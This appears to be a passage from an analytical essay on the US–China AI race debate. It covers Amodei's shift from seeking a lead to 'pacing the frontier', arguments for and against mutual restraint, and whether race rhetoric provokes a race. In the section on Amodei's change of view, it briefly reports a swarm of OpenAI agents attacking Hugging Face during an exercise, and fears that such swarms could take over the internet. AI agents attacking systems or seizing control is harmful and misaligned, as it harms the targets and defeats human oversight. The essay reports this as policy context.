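Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a related position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it, until even its rivals found it better to accept. He credited a forthcoming RAND paper with roughly the same strategy, so he was drawing on policy research, but more on work about strategy than about Chinese views of AI risk.

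His essay on DeepSeek the following January made the argument more specific. If China could obtain millions of advanced chips, he expected a world with two AI powers. If it could not, the United States and its allies might lead alone for a time and might be able to make that lead last. He told ChinaTalk that he wrote the essay because people who hadn't followed the technology closely were misreading DeepSeek, which was a claim to expertise about AI rather than about China.

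Earlier that month, however, he and Matt Pottinger had written *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) for The Wall Street Journal. Pottinger had reported from China as a journalist and then served as deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The two men told the incoming administration that China was trying to catch up and called for strong export controls. The article represents Pottinger's views fairly, since he co-wrote it, but he has long favoured a tough line on Beijing, and a reader would not learn from one co-author how much specialists disagree.

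Others drew different conclusions from the same facts. In AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner accepted that the chip controls had slowed China down, but argued that they only postponed a world in which China has very powerful AI. If so, a plan that depends on the United States being alone at the front won't work for long. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare that a narrower gap made cooperation the rational American response. The table illustrates their point, because a country with little chance of pulling far ahead can't give racing the value of 5 in the last row, and so needs less confidence in China before restraint becomes worthwhile.

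Anthropic continued to argue for an American lead. In December 2025 it sent Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva and now worked for the company, to testify to the Senate. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to extend the lead. He supported the company's position on chips but may still have thought talks were useful. McGuire, for example, supports both tighter controls and a safety dialogue.

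By July 2025 the premise was official policy. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Vice President J.D. Vance had already told a summit in Paris that February that he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. The administration assumed in the plan that somebody would win the race, so it neither argued that China would refuse mutual restraint nor addressed what Beijing might accept.

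Politicians and companies have also used the premise against measures much smaller than a pause. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has made a similar argument against rules on using copyrighted material.

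This applies the argument too broadly. The worked example is about slowing the most advanced development, where the United States could plausibly lose its lead by acting alone. A rule that makes a company pay authors, or test a model for a few weeks before release, might reduce that lead very little. Even someone certain that China would never pause could support such a rule.

### Arguments for restraint

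Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had written in 2020 about misunderstanding between East Asia and the West, attacked the idea of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the story was in the West, and that many of them stood to gain from investment or looser rules. The actual race to AGI was mainly between American companies.

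Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of China fits Ding's findings about divided authority and economic motives. But he describes what China was trying to do in 2025, while *p* depends on how China would respond to American restraint. A government that isn't chasing superintelligence could still refuse any limit that Washington proposed. If he is right, his claim affects *p* less than it affects how much the United States would lose by holding back alone. That loss would be smaller because nobody would be racing to overtake it.

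Rendall and colleagues put the point more cautiously in October 2026, after Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Unlike many of the writers on either side, they cite a China specialist, Paul Triolo, on several points, including that an American victory is not guaranteed. They represent his views fairly and, if anything, understate them, since he says in the subtitle of his *Cairo Review* article, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that there will be no winners.

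Some supporters of restraint also doubt that a Chinese lead would be as bad as Americans fear. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of role-playing games about AI races. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the AI companies as more irresponsible than either government. The researchers who ran the games, living in Britain and the United States, had grown more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries. The games reflect what the players assumed about China, and all of the players could have been wrong.

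Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, goes furthest. The group, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the group's scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal in which the US and Chinese governments would regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wanted roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to allow time to make AI systems safe.

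AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". The group can therefore recommend the plan without thinking that Beijing will probably agree, as long as it thinks a race would be terrible. If mutual racing were worth 0.5 in the example, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above about 6%.

This makes Kimmel's criticism less damaging than it first appears. He thinks Beijing may see a deal like Plan A as a covert way to contain China's rise and is reluctant to offer the openness arms control needs. He is probably right, and he has dealt with Chinese officials professionally, which the plan's main author has not. But an unlikely deal can still be worth seeking. To reject the plan, Kimmel would have to argue that its chances are close to zero, that an attempt would do harm, or that a race is less dangerous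 than Kokotajlo believes. He comes closest to the second argument, since he expects Chinese suspicion and wants early talks to focus on what is achievable.

At the end of July 2026 a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for slowing the most advanced AI development. The Center for American Progress, which wants the two governments to discuss the idea, admitted that nobody knew how either would respond. That uncertainty is a good reason to ask, but it leaves open what an official should do if the answer is vague, as answers in official talks have usually been. It is also unclear what the two sides would be agreeing to. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pausing".

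### Amodei's change of recommendation

Amodei, who had been a leading advocate of securing a lead, adopted the letter's phrase in an essay that September. His reasons for slowing down had almost nothing to do with greater hope about China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet, and he thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. For this part of the argument, he cites technical investigators and reports from the AI companies.

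In the example, Amodei lowered the value of racing but barely changed *p*. He wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible", and calls agreement on a full pause unlikely. According to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

Anthropic's CEO proposed a way for the United States to show restraint without China's agreement. He wants outside evaluators inside each company first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his view that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to have room to slow down. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2024 and 2025, except that he now wants to give up some of that lead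 to improve safety.

He did propose four levels of cooperation with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modeled on the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The New Indian Express objects that those talks limited missiles, which satellites could count. Several contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel".

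The New Indian Express also counted three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chan and Sheehan would have divided the space differently, since they regard such exchanges as the most achievable form of cooperation. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, makes another fair criticism in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei would have to explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter.

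In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questioned whether the United States would lose much by slowing down unilaterally. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, because they learn from American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes train directly on American models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

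If following American companies saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of access to new models they could learn from. The real gap might then stay the same or widen. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. On this view, holding back alone might be worth nearly as much as racing. If the two were worth the same, *p* would not matter in the example.

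The argument is stronger for delaying releases than for slowing development, but delaying releases does much less to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company exercise, and a rule about public release would not have stopped them. The estimates also assume that Chinese developers would not find their own ways to advance when they had less to copy. Critics of any slowdown expect them to try. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China gains by speeding up while others slow down.

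According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a follow-up essay that Amodei had published by December discusses American legislation at length and proposes five minimum elements for it. Congress could pass such a law regardless of what it believed about Beijing.

### Whether belief in a race helps to cause one

The argument that American leaders may help to start a race by thinking it is unavoidable is older than the current AI models. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the risks of race rhetoric, and adds that a race makes precautions and dialogue less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

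Scholars of international relations call the mechanism a security dilemma. One country speeds up to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and speeds up too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring this dilemma and says his emphasis on hostility towards China makes it worse.

The claim holds only if Americans' belief in a race changes what they do. That belief clearly has some effect, since the administration built its AI policy around winning. But many people who cite China when arguing against regulation had other reasons to oppose it, so the race may sometimes have been their justification rather than their motive.

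Beijing also has to notice and feel threatened, and there is strong evidence that it does. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", Chen reported, although Amodei was asking American companies to slow down. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci points to an effect on Western opinion as well. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. He notes that the study tested the public, not the leaders who would decide.

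Finally, the argument depends on China responding by racing harder, and the evidence for that is thin. The best example is Ding's finding that the Chinese military spent more on AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, though this concerns an American programme rather than American talk. Americans have since spoken openly about racing to AGI for at least two years. If such talk readily set off a race, China should by now look more committed to superintelligence than Rendall and colleagues found it. They can reply that China may lack the chips or may react later, which is possible but isn't evidence that China has raced harder in response.

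The best reply to the whole claim is that the race would exist without the rhetoric. China announced its aim of leading the world in AI in 2017, well before anyone in Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. American companies compete with each other for customers and investors, as Ó hÉigeartaigh himself points out. Chinese officials can see American data centres, chip rules and models like Mythos for themselves, so they would have little reason to relax if American politicians stopped talking about a race but changed nothing else.

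That reply is convincing against the idea that words cause a race, but less so for policies that people adopt because they believe the words. A crash programme for AGI would give Chinese planners an actual policy to respond to, and so does a chip rule that aims at the largest possible lead. Companies can also push each other to race. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example on safety, and so induces others to race as well.

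Believing in a race can also keep officials from testing that belief. An official who is sure that the Chinese won't pause has no reason to offer a mutual slowdown, so he never finds out whether they would have refused. Neither government is known to have made such an offer in the official talks. This version of the claim doesn't require Beijing to react to anything, and it has more support than the others. But it shows only that the forecast remains untested, so Bessent could still be right.

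### Influence and agreement

Nearly every argument in this debate matches some China specialist's view on some point, which can make specialists seem more influential than they have been.

A few connections are documented. Pottinger co-wrote an article with Amodei, and Chhabra went from leading the Geneva delegation to speaking for Anthropic in the Senate. Even in these cases, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Amodei had proposed that democracies lead in AI three months before the article appeared, so Pottinger may have lent support to a view Amodei already held. Anthropic may have hired Chhabra because he shared that view.

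In other cases the arguments only resemble an expert's judgment. Aschenbrenner's essays have reportedly been influential in US policy circles, and the commission proposed its Manhattan Project five months after he published them, but it could have found the idea elsewhere. Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause matches McGuire's view, but Bessent has negotiated with Chinese officials himself and could have reached that conclusion on his own.

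The influence of technology executives is easier to trace. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as part of a years-long campaign by Wang and others. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese domination the greatest single risk of AI. Bessent said much the same to the Economic Club of New York in June 2026. He may have reached this view independently, but it was already familiar in Washington, and executives with a great deal of money at stake had worked hard to promote it.

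AI governance researchers may have unintentionally helped the racing side. Triolo traces the American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling computing power. Researchers developed the idea largely to make AI safer, but the US government has used it mainly to stay ahead of China. Several proposals for mutual restraint still depend on it.

The influence of these judgments is easiest to trace in writing that supports restraint. Amodei links to the July letter when he explains what he means by pacing, and ChinaTalk's article on a unilateral slowdown builds on work by the AI Futures Project and by Anton Leicht of Carnegie. None of this has yet visibly changed US or Chinese policy.

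Plan A influenced at least one China specialist, Kimmel. He ran his poll to understand why former negotiators and the AI safety community had such different expectations of proposals like Plan A. He concluded that safety researchers need to explain themselves better to officials worn down by years of difficult talks with Beijing, and to those who mainly want the United States to win.
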